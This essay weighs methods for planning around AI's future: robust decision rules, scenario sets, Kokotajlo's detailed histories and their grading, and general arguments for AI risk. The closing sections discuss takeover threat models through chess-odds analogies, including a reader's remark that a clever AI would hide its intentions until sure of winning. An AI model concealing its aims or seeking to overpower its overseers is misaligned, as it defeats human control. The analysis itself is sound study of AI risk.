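Plan P has the highest expected value, 7.6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 6). But if AI advances fast, P scores 2 and R scores 9, so a government that chose P would have a regret of 7. Q is never more than 3 points behind the best plan, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret picks Q.

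The choice between P and Q depends on how likely the fast future is. Keep the probability of "stalled" at 0.2 and call the probability of "fast" *f*, so that "slow" has the remaining 0.8 − *f*. The expected values are then:

P = 9.2 − 8*f*
Q = 6.8 − *f*
R = 2.8 + 6*f*

Q is better than P when *f* is above about 34%, and R is better than Q above about 57%. Two officials who put the probability of the fast future at 40% and 55% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose Q. If they put it at 25% and 40%, the disagreement affects the decision, because the first should choose P and the second Q.

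Regret is a flawed measure because it depends on which other plans are available, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out. Suppose the government could also choose a reckless plan S, which scores 15 in the slow future and 0 in the other two. Q would then be 8 points behind the best plan in the slow future, while P's largest regret would still be 7, so the rule would switch from Q to P. Yet P and Q haven't changed, and the government doesn't want S. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which a losing candidate changes who wins.

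They prefer a fixed standard of what counts as good enough. With a pass mark of 5, Q passes in all three futures, P in two and R in one, and adding S to the options doesn't change these results. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) had defended a similar rule called robust satisficing. Under this rule, a planner decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

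A fixed standard also suits existential risk better than regret does. If every available plan ends in extinction in some future, they all have zero regret in that future, because none did worse than the others. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. People would call this a catastrophe even if they learned at the same time that nothing could have stopped it.

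### Twenty policies for Europe

CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies the idea to European policy on AI, using expert judgement instead of a table of scores. It uses the think tank's five scenarios, in which AI progress levels off (Plateau), a few companies dominate (Big AI), the United States and China race (Arms Race), governments cooperate after an accident or a clear warning (Diplomacy), or AI automates its own development (Takeoff).

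The team started with more than forty policies. Evaluators rated how urgent each policy was, how hard it would be to carry out, whether politicians might accept it, and how well it held up across the scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending each policy and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies and flagged any policy as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious downside in particular scenarios.

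One of the twenty recommendations is a unified European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG considers this critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, where access to capital decides who can compete, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. CFG also recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend power grids and other infrastructure against hackers, both of which would help in most futures.

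### Hidden probabilities

Neither CFG nor the Government Office for Science says how likely its scenarios are. A critic can reply that the choice of scenarios still implies probabilities. CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did this because misuse mattered more for policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such futures were unlikely. A policy of restricting these models could therefore look more robust than it is.

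Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has the same problem. In the example, R passes in one future out of three and P in two. If the planners divide "fast" into three versions and R passes in each, R passes in three futures out of five and P in only two. R now ranks above P because the planners wrote more stories about fast progress. Counting this way treats every future as equally likely.

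Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer, which is to test a plan against a range of probabilities instead of a list of futures, as the formulas above do with *f*. If the evidence is too poor to support any exact value of *f*, then no value is the right one, and planners can measure how much of the range a plan covers without estimating how likely each value is to be right. They admit that this answer doesn't work for a list of futures, since exactly one future will happen. It also fits badly with how many planners talk, because calling a probability "unknown" suggests that a correct figure exists.

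The objection matters less when one plan passes in every future. Q still passes if it reaches 5 in each version of the fast future, however the planners divide it up. Convergence Analysis expected most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, and accepted that people would then have to judge which scenarios were more likely. In those cases it is probably best to publish the turning points, such as the 34% and 57% above, and let readers apply their own probabilities. Robalino and Lempert did this for carbon taxes, showing which policy did best under different probabilities of severe climate damage.

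### Robust or timid

A robust plan can be too cautious. At the original probabilities, Q's expected value is one point lower than P's. CFG says it favours robust and tractable policies over those that suit only particular scenarios or are politically difficult. This preference could exclude the policies that matter most for existential risk. Suppose a policy scores 0 in four futures and 100 in a fifth that has a one in ten chance of happening. Its expected value is 10, which is higher than that of a policy that scores 7 in every future, but it would do badly in a vote on robustness.

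The answer depends on what counts as good enough. If the standard is that humanity survives, a set of policies that does nothing about Takeoff fails in that scenario, so the planners have to add something that works there, even if it is useless in the others. CFG's list is also fairly bold, since it includes a jointly governed European institution with enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

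CFG's plan may be robust to how AI develops, but it relies heavily on European governments agreeing to nearly all of it. CFG warns that the policies depend on one another and that partial implementation would undermine the whole. It also rates the political prospects of the capital market, one of its most urgent recommendations, as low.

### Why not maximize expected value?

Thorstad argues that expected value may be the right standard for judging a decision without being a good method for making one. This is a reply to philosophers who might accept the argument so far but still ask why planners shouldn't simply choose the plan with the highest expected value. Calculating the expected value of every kindness to one's family would probably make family life worse. Similarly, an institution might get better results from scenarios or simulations than from an elaborate calculation with unreliable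 inputs. Hilton had taken much the same position.

The question then is whether planning across several futures works, and there is little evidence on this. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has been able to observe whether the methods work, because they are new and the decisions are meant to bring benefits over very long periods. Existing studies cover how people use the methods and what they think of them. The failures of traditional forecasting don't show that these methods work, since they would support any alternative equally well.

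Thorstad and Mogensen had addressed a related problem in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), which concerns everyday choices rather than robust planning. Getting up early might affect people centuries from now, but nobody can work out how. They argued that people can rationally make such choices using simple rules that leave out most of the distant effects. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* challenges the step from familiar cases to the far future. A rule that works well despite surprises over a few years may not do so over a thousand. The same doubt applies to robust planning, though it is less serious for a 20-year plan to prevent a pandemic than for an attempt to shape the next millennium.

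### When every scenario is wrong

In Plateau, one of CFG's five scenarios, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026 and investors have stopped paying for ever-larger models. Neither had happened by December 2026. The story was right that programmers would routinely use AI agents by the middle of the year, but anyone who had planned around Plateau alone would have been badly prepared. That is a good argument for having the other four scenarios, though it doesn't show that reality will stay close to any of them.

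The Government Office for Science says that the real future will contain elements of each of its scenarios and could move from one to another. This is sensible, but it makes the scenarios almost impossible to refute, because nearly any outcome will resemble some mixture of the five. It also means that officials can't put them directly into a table like the one above, which works only if exactly one future happens.

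Exploratory modelling covers more possibilities, and planners can revise their scenarios as events unfold, but neither helps with a danger nobody has imagined. Some theorists suggest that a plan which does well across the known futures is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but Mogensen and Thorstad were not sure they could endorse this. Hilton drew a comparison with engineers, who build a bridge to carry many times the load they expect in case their estimates are wrong. Stores of food and protective equipment provide a similar margin and could be useful in a disaster that no scenario included.

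## The case for writing one detailed history, and how two have fared

Daniel Kokotajlo prefers to write out one future year by year, with dates and numbers. He tries to make it as plausible as he can at that level of detail, though he doesn't expect it to come true. He thinks he learns things by writing it that he would miss in a general argument.

In June 2021 he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts held a two-day online workshop to practise this. They planned, according to *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, for people to write plausible histories of the future, criticize the implausible parts of one another's, then revise and repeat. A reader might ask whether the American government would have stepped in at some point, or how twenty nations agreed not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need realistic views to begin with, because they would write down the views they had and improve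 them.

Kokotajlo published his own contribution that August as *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He followed a simple procedure:

1. Write a history of 2022.
2. Assume that it happened, and write the history of 2023 that would most plausibly follow.
3. Do the same for each later year.

Each year only has to be plausible given the years before it, but the whole story is still very unlikely, because the probabilities multiply as they did in the asteroid plan. Kokotajlo fully expected the real world to diverge quickly. He claimed only that he knew of no other story as detailed that was clearly more plausible.

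### What the writer learns

Kokotajlo's main reason for writing a detailed history was that trying to write a concrete example can show you that something is more or less likely than you thought. He also thought that most serious conversation about the future was very abstract, and that stories were a neglected complement. Most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run forwards and nobody arranges them to prove a point. Christiano had written some stories about AI catastrophe that people found helpful, but they had no dates or numbers, and Kokotajlo wanted more detail.

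His median date for advanced AI was then around 2029, so he was surprised when AI seemed about to take over sooner than that in his draft. In his unfinished chapter on 2027, it does. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he published the chapters up to 2026 and never finished the rest. When he announced *AI 2027*, he said he had "chickened out".

Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. He asked them to name an ability that AI would need for a takeover but didn't already have in the story, at least in a weak form. The question is useful because anyone who accepts every chapter up to 2026 but rejects the ending has to say which step fails.

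Kokotajlo gave another example in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*. His essay has a long passage on what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings and desires, and he said he thought to ask that question only because he had reached that part of the story.

### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, proposed a less ambitious method called nearcasting. He wanted to know how serious the threat from misaligned AI was, partly to decide which grants to make. Estimates of the risk ranged from about 1% to about 99%, and it was hard to say anything about a technology that might be decades away.

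A nearcast answers such questions assuming that transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives in a world much like today's. Usually this means that companies build it soon, using current methods. Karnofsky compared this to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up.

Nearcasters don't have to believe that transformative AI will arrive soon, so a late arrival doesn't prove them wrong. They also have less to invent, because they can use the companies, laws and computer chips that already exist. But if transformative AI arrives in 2045, built by a method nobody has thought of yet, their answers may not apply.

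Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried the method with a colleague in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*. They imagined that a fictional company called Magma was close to building transformative AI, and each estimated the chance that it would avoid an existential catastrophe. Lifland said 25% and his co-author said 56%. He thought doubling the effort spent on safety would change the risk by about 3%, and she thought 0.4%. Their disagreement couldn't have come from different views about when AI would arrive or who would build it, because the scenario specified both.

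### Writing *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo returned to the full method with a team. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over the programming, then the rest of the research, and by the end of 2027 it is far more capable than any human.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about how events might unfold. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

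*AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular one. In the first they finished, the race to build AI continues and humanity loses control. They then wrote a second branch, from roughly the same starting point, in which the leading AI company slows down and things go better. They didn't present either ending as a recommendation. *AI 2027* was meant to predict accurately, unlike the later *AI 2040*.

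They also offered $2,500 for any high-quality rival scenario. They hoped that making concrete predictions and encouraging public disagreement would let people see years later who had been right.

### The most likely year and the median

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Many readers, however, took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI in 2027.

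Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029, and 43% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The median is later because a technology can arrive decades late but can't arrive before today.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team chose the date, and it had moved to 2028 by the time they published. They considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of work without changing its implications. Anyone who treated 2027 as a deadline was therefore using a date the authors thought was probably too early.

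Writing a story step by step can also make its events happen too fast. Suppose a project has three steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who always chooses the most likely duration will have the project finish in three years. But the chance that every step takes one year is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, and the median for the whole project is six years.

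One author replied that the team hadn't followed this rule mechanically. They mixed what seemed most likely at each point with what made the whole trajectory plausible. For example, no particular breakthrough in algorithms was likely in any given month, but they expected some overall, so they included a few.

### How the 2021 essay did

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* more than a year before ChatGPT came out. The table shows some of its main predictions and their outcomes, which come mostly from his conversation with Collier.

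| Chapter | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover the cost of training their models | Right |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes widespread, and by 2026 the internet has split into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
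| 2025 | Developers get better answers by running models for longer, more than by making them bigger | Right |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, with opponents who didn't know they were playing a machine |
| 2025 | Safety researchers set traps to tempt AI into treachery, and get confusing results | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful for serious work | Right |
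| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Too low, since Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions |

Some of the errors are hard to pin down. Kokotajlo said that he had basically missed on propaganda, but also that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realizing, or else negligible. This may well be true, but a prediction consistent with both possibilities can't be scored. The essay's chapter on 2024 also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, which shows that anyone writing a story about future technology has to guess at politics too.

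Kokotajlo sometimes got the outcome right and the cause wrong. He expected developers to create AI agents by training language models to play large numbers of games, but they mostly trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. His essay would have given readers a good idea of what AI would be able to do by 2026, but anyone who used it to decide which research to restrict, in order to slow the development of agents, would have chosen the wrong research.

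*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outside assessment of the chapters on 2022 to 2024. The evaluator found 35 predictions and judged 19 completely correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The completely correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Predictions about technology were generally more accurate than those about society.

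This evaluation was rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo at the time. The evaluator and Collier reached opposite verdicts on Kokotajlo's prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. The evaluator listed it among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo didn't object.

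### Grading *AI 2027*

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the team graded the 2025 part of its second history. For each number in the story, they estimated how fast the world was moving relative to it. If the story had a figure reaching a level in four months and it really took eight, the pace would be 0.5. They grouped the numbers into categories, combined the categories, and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

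The results varied a lot. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annual revenue of about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. The leading company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. The estimated effect of AI on the speed of AI research was much smaller than predicted, mainly because the authors had decided that their estimate for early 2025 was too high.

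The overall figure depends on how you average. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Counting every prediction equally would have made the scenario look more accurate, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors reasonably preferred to average by category, because they were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself.

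In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who did the grading, added that the pace looked closer to 75% in a preliminary analysis of newer data.

The grading can also be used to forecast. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But this adjustment assumes that the world is following the same route at a different speed. If AI became excellent at coding but stayed poor at choosing which experiments to run, there would be no reason to expect the rest of the story to happen, even later.

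Most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace, but some were very easy. For example, the story says that AI companies train their models to follow a written set of rules. The authors point out that this was already true when they published.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from autumn 2025, found the world only about a month behind the story. A commenter replied that the predictions were made only a few months ahead, and that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have expected a much larger error. Another reader, a sceptic, said that his expectations for the technology diverged from the story only at the start of 2027, when OpenBrain's AI no longer needs human researchers to keep improving. If believers and sceptics expected much the same thing in 2025, a good score for that year can't show which of them is right about 2027.

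### Behind schedule and ahead of it

By November 2026 there was evidence about the step on which the rest of the story depends, AI speeding up AI research. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (reported in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

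The world can be five months ahead of the story on this measure and still have moved at only 75% of the predicted pace overall. The 75% figure describes how far a range of indicators, including test scores and what investors will pay for a company, have moved since April 2025. The 1.7 figure describes only how much AI is currently speeding up progress at one company.

The evidence is also harder to check than a test score, which anyone can look up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up were at the bottom of that range, the world would be nowhere near five months ahead of the story.

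Still, the estimate changed the team's minds. In August, the team had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts were only slightly earlier than before and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, it found that even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

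The April 2025 story may turn out to be closer to the truth than the forecasts its authors made after months of comparing it with events. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If 2027 proves to be the right year, the authors deserve credit for the story, but their later forecasts will count against them.

### titotal's critique

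In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model the authors had used to support the date. He went through the code and argued that the model was badly designed, whatever the right date might be.

Part of the model extends a trend in what METR calls the time horizon. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model started at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. In one version, to which the authors gave 45% of the weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then:

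4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

After 45 months, the time horizon has doubled infinitely many times, whatever its starting point. If AI could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025, the curve would still reach infinity in the same month. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder (AI that can do the work of the best programmers much faster and more cheaply) was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

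titotal also complained that the authors had treated the 10% as certain, although it made a great difference to the result. He showed that many other curves fit the same data and lead to very different dates, and thought that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published that December, accepted part of this. The forecasters had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Under Lifland's assumptions, fixing those mistakes and a few smaller problems moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. titotal's direct corrections accounted for nine months of that change. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

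But they defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI system that is better than humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of computing power can build one, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This is a good argument that growth will eventually speed up, if such a system is possible, but it doesn't support the 10% figure or show when the speedup begins.

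The authors also argued that people have to make decisions about AI with or without a good model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is considering an expensive investment whose benefits come over decades. If she ignores AGI because it is too speculative, she is in effect assuming that it is far away. They thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models* supports their view and adds that titotal mostly criticized the few people who might be reacting too strongly to AI, when far more people were doing almost nothing about it.

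The model mattered less to the story than many readers supposed. Lifland said it had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Kokotajlo said the team had worked on both at the same time and used the model mostly as a check, though they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. A bug in the code therefore doesn't invalidate the whole story, but the date rested largely on the team's judgement, and the charts were not a good reason to trust it. The November 2026 forecasts don't show that the curve was sound either, because they rest mostly on evidence that nobody had in 2025.

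### What two histories can show

Scott Alexander began *Introducing AI 2027* with the 2021 essay, writing that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing some exceptions. People remember the essay because it did well. If 40 people had each written a five-year history with an independent 5% chance of doing as well, the chance of at least one success would have been 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. We would now be discussing whichever histories succeeded and ignoring the rest.

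This is probably not the main explanation, because there seem to have been far fewer rivals than that. Other people wrote stories for the workshops, but Kokotajlo told Collier that fleshed-out predictions of this kind were quite rare. He had also publicly committed himself to this essay, rather than choosing it afterwards from many drafts.

A bigger problem is that the predictions in one story depend on one another. Anyone who guessed in 2021 that language models would keep improving as companies spent more on them could have predicted the hype, the revenue, the cost of training and the useful assistants. That was an excellent guess, and few people made it. But the 19 predictions the evaluator judged correct are closer to a few independent successes than to 19.

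There is a little evidence from 2025 on how the stories compare with ordinary forecasts of the same things. Forecasters surveyed that year also expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, while *AI 2027* was nearly right about OpenAI's. This suggests that *AI 2027* did about as well as the survey on the benchmark and perhaps better on revenue.

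Detailed stories do give graders more to check. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, covers eight major predictions. After two years, the grader judged three to be on track, one clearly wrong, and the other four open or too early to grade.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues did much of the grading themselves. They seem to have been fairly strict, and they published their numbers so that others could check them. But they also decided which sentences counted as predictions and what counted as a match, and a less sympathetic grader might have decided differently.

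The grading also leaves out the events that matter most for existential risk. Kokotajlo stopped the 2021 essay just before the takeover, and nobody can yet grade the later parts of *AI 2027*. Collier, who found some of those parts implausible, asked him how much his record should persuade her. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." In the essay he had foreseen the move from models that predict text to models that write it, then to models that reason in notes to themselves, and then to agents. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead, but it requires more changes of this size, including entirely new designs for AI systems.

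His record is a good reason to take seriously what he says about the next year or two of AI development. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI would try to take over, because neither history has yet been tested on that kind of question.

### Should critics write their own?

Kokotajlo expected people to use his mistakes against him. In the 2021 essay, he asked anyone who did so to produce a similarly detailed but more accurate story that they had written in 2021, and said he would "bow deeply in respect" if they could.

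In a later forum discussion, one commenter thought this was too much to ask. They argued that a critic can find a real fault in one part of a story without predicting nearly everything else about AI and society, and that the extra work might put useful critics off. Another compared Kokotajlo to someone who redecorates a shared room after years of neglect. If people who never helped complain about the result, he can fairly ask them to paint some of it themselves. A third replied that if he had brought in plants, someone allergic to them could object without offering to redecorate.

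Kokotajlo's request makes sense when the argument is about whose judgement is better. Every detailed story contains mistakes, so a list of them doesn't show much until somebody compares them with the mistakes in another story from the same time. But the request would be a poor answer to titotal's point about the curve. A formula that gives the same date whether AI can initially do 15 minutes of work or a nanosecond of it is flawed, even if the person who noticed has nothing better to offer. Lifland and Kokotajlo said that criticism without an alternative was helpful, and they paid money for it.

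titotal did in fact write a rival story, called "Slopworld", though he said it was not a forecast. One commenter on the autumn 2025 check wanted something more directly comparable, a slower history running to about 2028 with predictions for the same tests. Graders could then see which of the two stories the world was following.

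## The case for general arguments without a scenario

Some people who worry about AI would turn down Kokotajlo's challenge to write a better history because they don't think anyone needs one. A doctor can advise a heavy smoker to stop without predicting which disease he will get or in what year. On this view, people can also know enough about an existential risk to act on it without knowing how events will go.

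*General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of arguing that AI deserves attention. A specific argument includes details about how AI will develop and exactly how it threatens humanity's long-term future, and the most specific ones describe the whole threat. A general argument leaves out most of these details.

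The post gives an example of a general argument and a specific one, both starting from the premise that transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century. The general argument adds only that its arrival would probably be one of the best opportunities to improve the long-term future. The specific argument adds that events could then roughly follow one of Christiano's stories of AI catastrophe, and that most of the future's value would be lost.

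Many arguments fall between general arguments and concrete scenarios. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued that an AI takeover is plausible, in which AI systems with goals people wouldn't want end up making the most important decisions. His argument is about one particular danger, and much of it depends on the field continuing to use machine learning, but he doesn't argue for any particular way a takeover would happen. One commenter thought even Christiano's story was less specific than the post suggested, because it leaves so much to the imagination. *AI 2027* is much more specific, with dates and a named company.

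### When a scenario fails

One defense of general arguments is that expert disagreement about which AI disasters are plausible counts only against specific arguments. Critics sometimes cite this disagreement to dismiss work on AI risk, but showing that Paul Christiano's disaster scenario couldn't happen wouldn't show that AI is safe.

Refuting a scenario should still weaken the general argument somewhat. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, with 8% for a takeover, 7% for a war and 5% for everything else. If a critic proves that the takeover is impossible, her estimate should fall to about 13% (12 out of the remaining 92). If the critic then rules out the war as well, it should fall to about 6%. She may still have good reason to work on AI, but her estimate should keep falling as more of her scenarios are ruled out.

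General arguments are also much less useful for deciding what to do. A commenter on the post agreed that they are the most likely to be correct, but compared them to knowing only that the climate is "messed up", probably because of people. Once you know that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, you can consider emitting less, removing the gases from the air or cooling the planet in other ways.

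In an imaginary conversation from the same discussion, Alice, a safety researcher, tells Bob that AGI will have a huge impact. Bob agrees, and worries about racial discrimination and military use. Alice then puts him to work on training AI with human feedback, so that it pursues the goals its makers intended. Nothing she said supports choosing this work over a campaign against military AI, which would address one of Bob's worries.

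The post's author accepted the criticism but still wanted newcomers to hear the general argument first. If people hear only one specific story and find a flaw in it, they may dismiss the whole subject. This seems right, as long as someone like Bob then gets a separate argument about which danger to work on.

### Predicting a defeat without the moves

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, explains how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, can't predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move. His guess would be the same for a weaker grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move he can find himself. But he expects Kasparov to beat the weaker grandmaster, and a draw or a loss would count against that prediction.

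His other example is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. For that, she has to know that the driver wants to get her there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city, but she doesn't have to know where the journey starts.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that there was no point in working through the details. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took a similar position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains that they are unsure when superintelligence will arrive but confident that it would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Three chapters of their book tell a story about an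 AI called Sable, but only to make the threat more concrete.

Yudkowsky's examples work because the goals are known. In chess, for instance, the rules make the players opponents. The chess analogy can't show whether a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival, which is one of the main points of disagreement. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares rely partly on a comparison with evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

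A chess game also starts with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* model, tested unequal forces by removing some of the chess program Stockfish's pieces. He estimated his own rating at about 1100, compared with 2200 for a master and about 3550 for Stockfish. These ratings gave him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
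|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Its queen | Won 9 of 10 |

He tried to avoid bad mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He concluded that there is always some disadvantage too large for intelligence to overcome. If people caught a rogue AI while they still controlled its electricity and its servers, it might be in the position of Stockfish without a queen.

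Chess programs have since made this result look less reassuring. Developers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, relayed a survey of fast games that Leela had played without its queen that spring. To break even, a person needed a rating of about 2600 to 2770 on Lichess, where titotal's rating for fast games was 1200. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program, playing without a rook, won 39 fast games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9.

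Leela does much worse when people have time to think. Its results without a rook were about 600 rating points lower in slow games than in fast ones, a larger gap than usual. Larry Kaufman, a 78-year-old grandmaster who helps run these programs, wrote in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that when Leela played without its queen, he generally lost fast games and won slower ones. The records may also overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people may stop playing or choose a harder setting once they start winning consistently, while people who are losing keep trying.

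The developers trained these versions on between 100,000 and 500,000 games, typically against programs that imitate human play. An AI attempting a takeover would probably have had far less practice, and might not get a second try. But titotal pointed out that the real world also involves secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. One of his readers added that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself until it was sure of winning.

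The analogy therefore supports a prediction of defeat if the AI wants to win and its advantage in skill is large enough to overcome any disadvantage in its starting position. Miles would answer that a superintelligence is so far ahead that the starting position hardly matters. titotal replied that the same reasoning would "prove" that Stockfish could reliably beat him without its queen. To judge how bad the AI's position would be, we have to ask what it would control, when people would notice and how quickly they could respond. The analogy was supposed to make such questions about how events unfold unnecessary.

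### Many ways to lose

Another argument for doing without a scenario is that an AI catastrophe could happen in many different ways. If so, arguing about any particular one is a waste of time. A critic who rules out an engineered virus still has to rule out cyberattacks, manipulation, and methods no human has thought of.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere noticed that people who break the risk into a series of necessary steps tend to get lower estimates. Soares had argued that this method is biased. Sempere thought that might be true, but that the risk might also really require several things to go wrong. For example, an AI that causes a great catastrophe may not cause extinction, so extinction needs its own estimate. Sempere put some weight on both explanations and estimated the risk at about 10%, well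 below the 80% that some others gave.

Sempere also distrusted arguments about what would happen with unlimited intelligence. An arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous, but this doesn't show how dangerous the next few generations will be, and some of the dangers may first appear in a milder form. General reasoning can also fail by missing a practical detail. In theory, a land value tax distorts nobody's decisions because owners can't change how much land there is, but someone has to measure the land's value without its buildings, and mistakes in that measurement could distort decisions.

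In the discussion of Sempere's essay, one reader pointed out that there are also many ways for people to defend themselves and for an attack to fail. The reader quoted Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who suspected that people thinking about AI risk have a habit by which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". For example, they might conclude that a regulation is worthless because it wouldn't stop every dangerous project. Grace thought real forces are usually finite. She called her suspicion a weak guess and possibly unfair.

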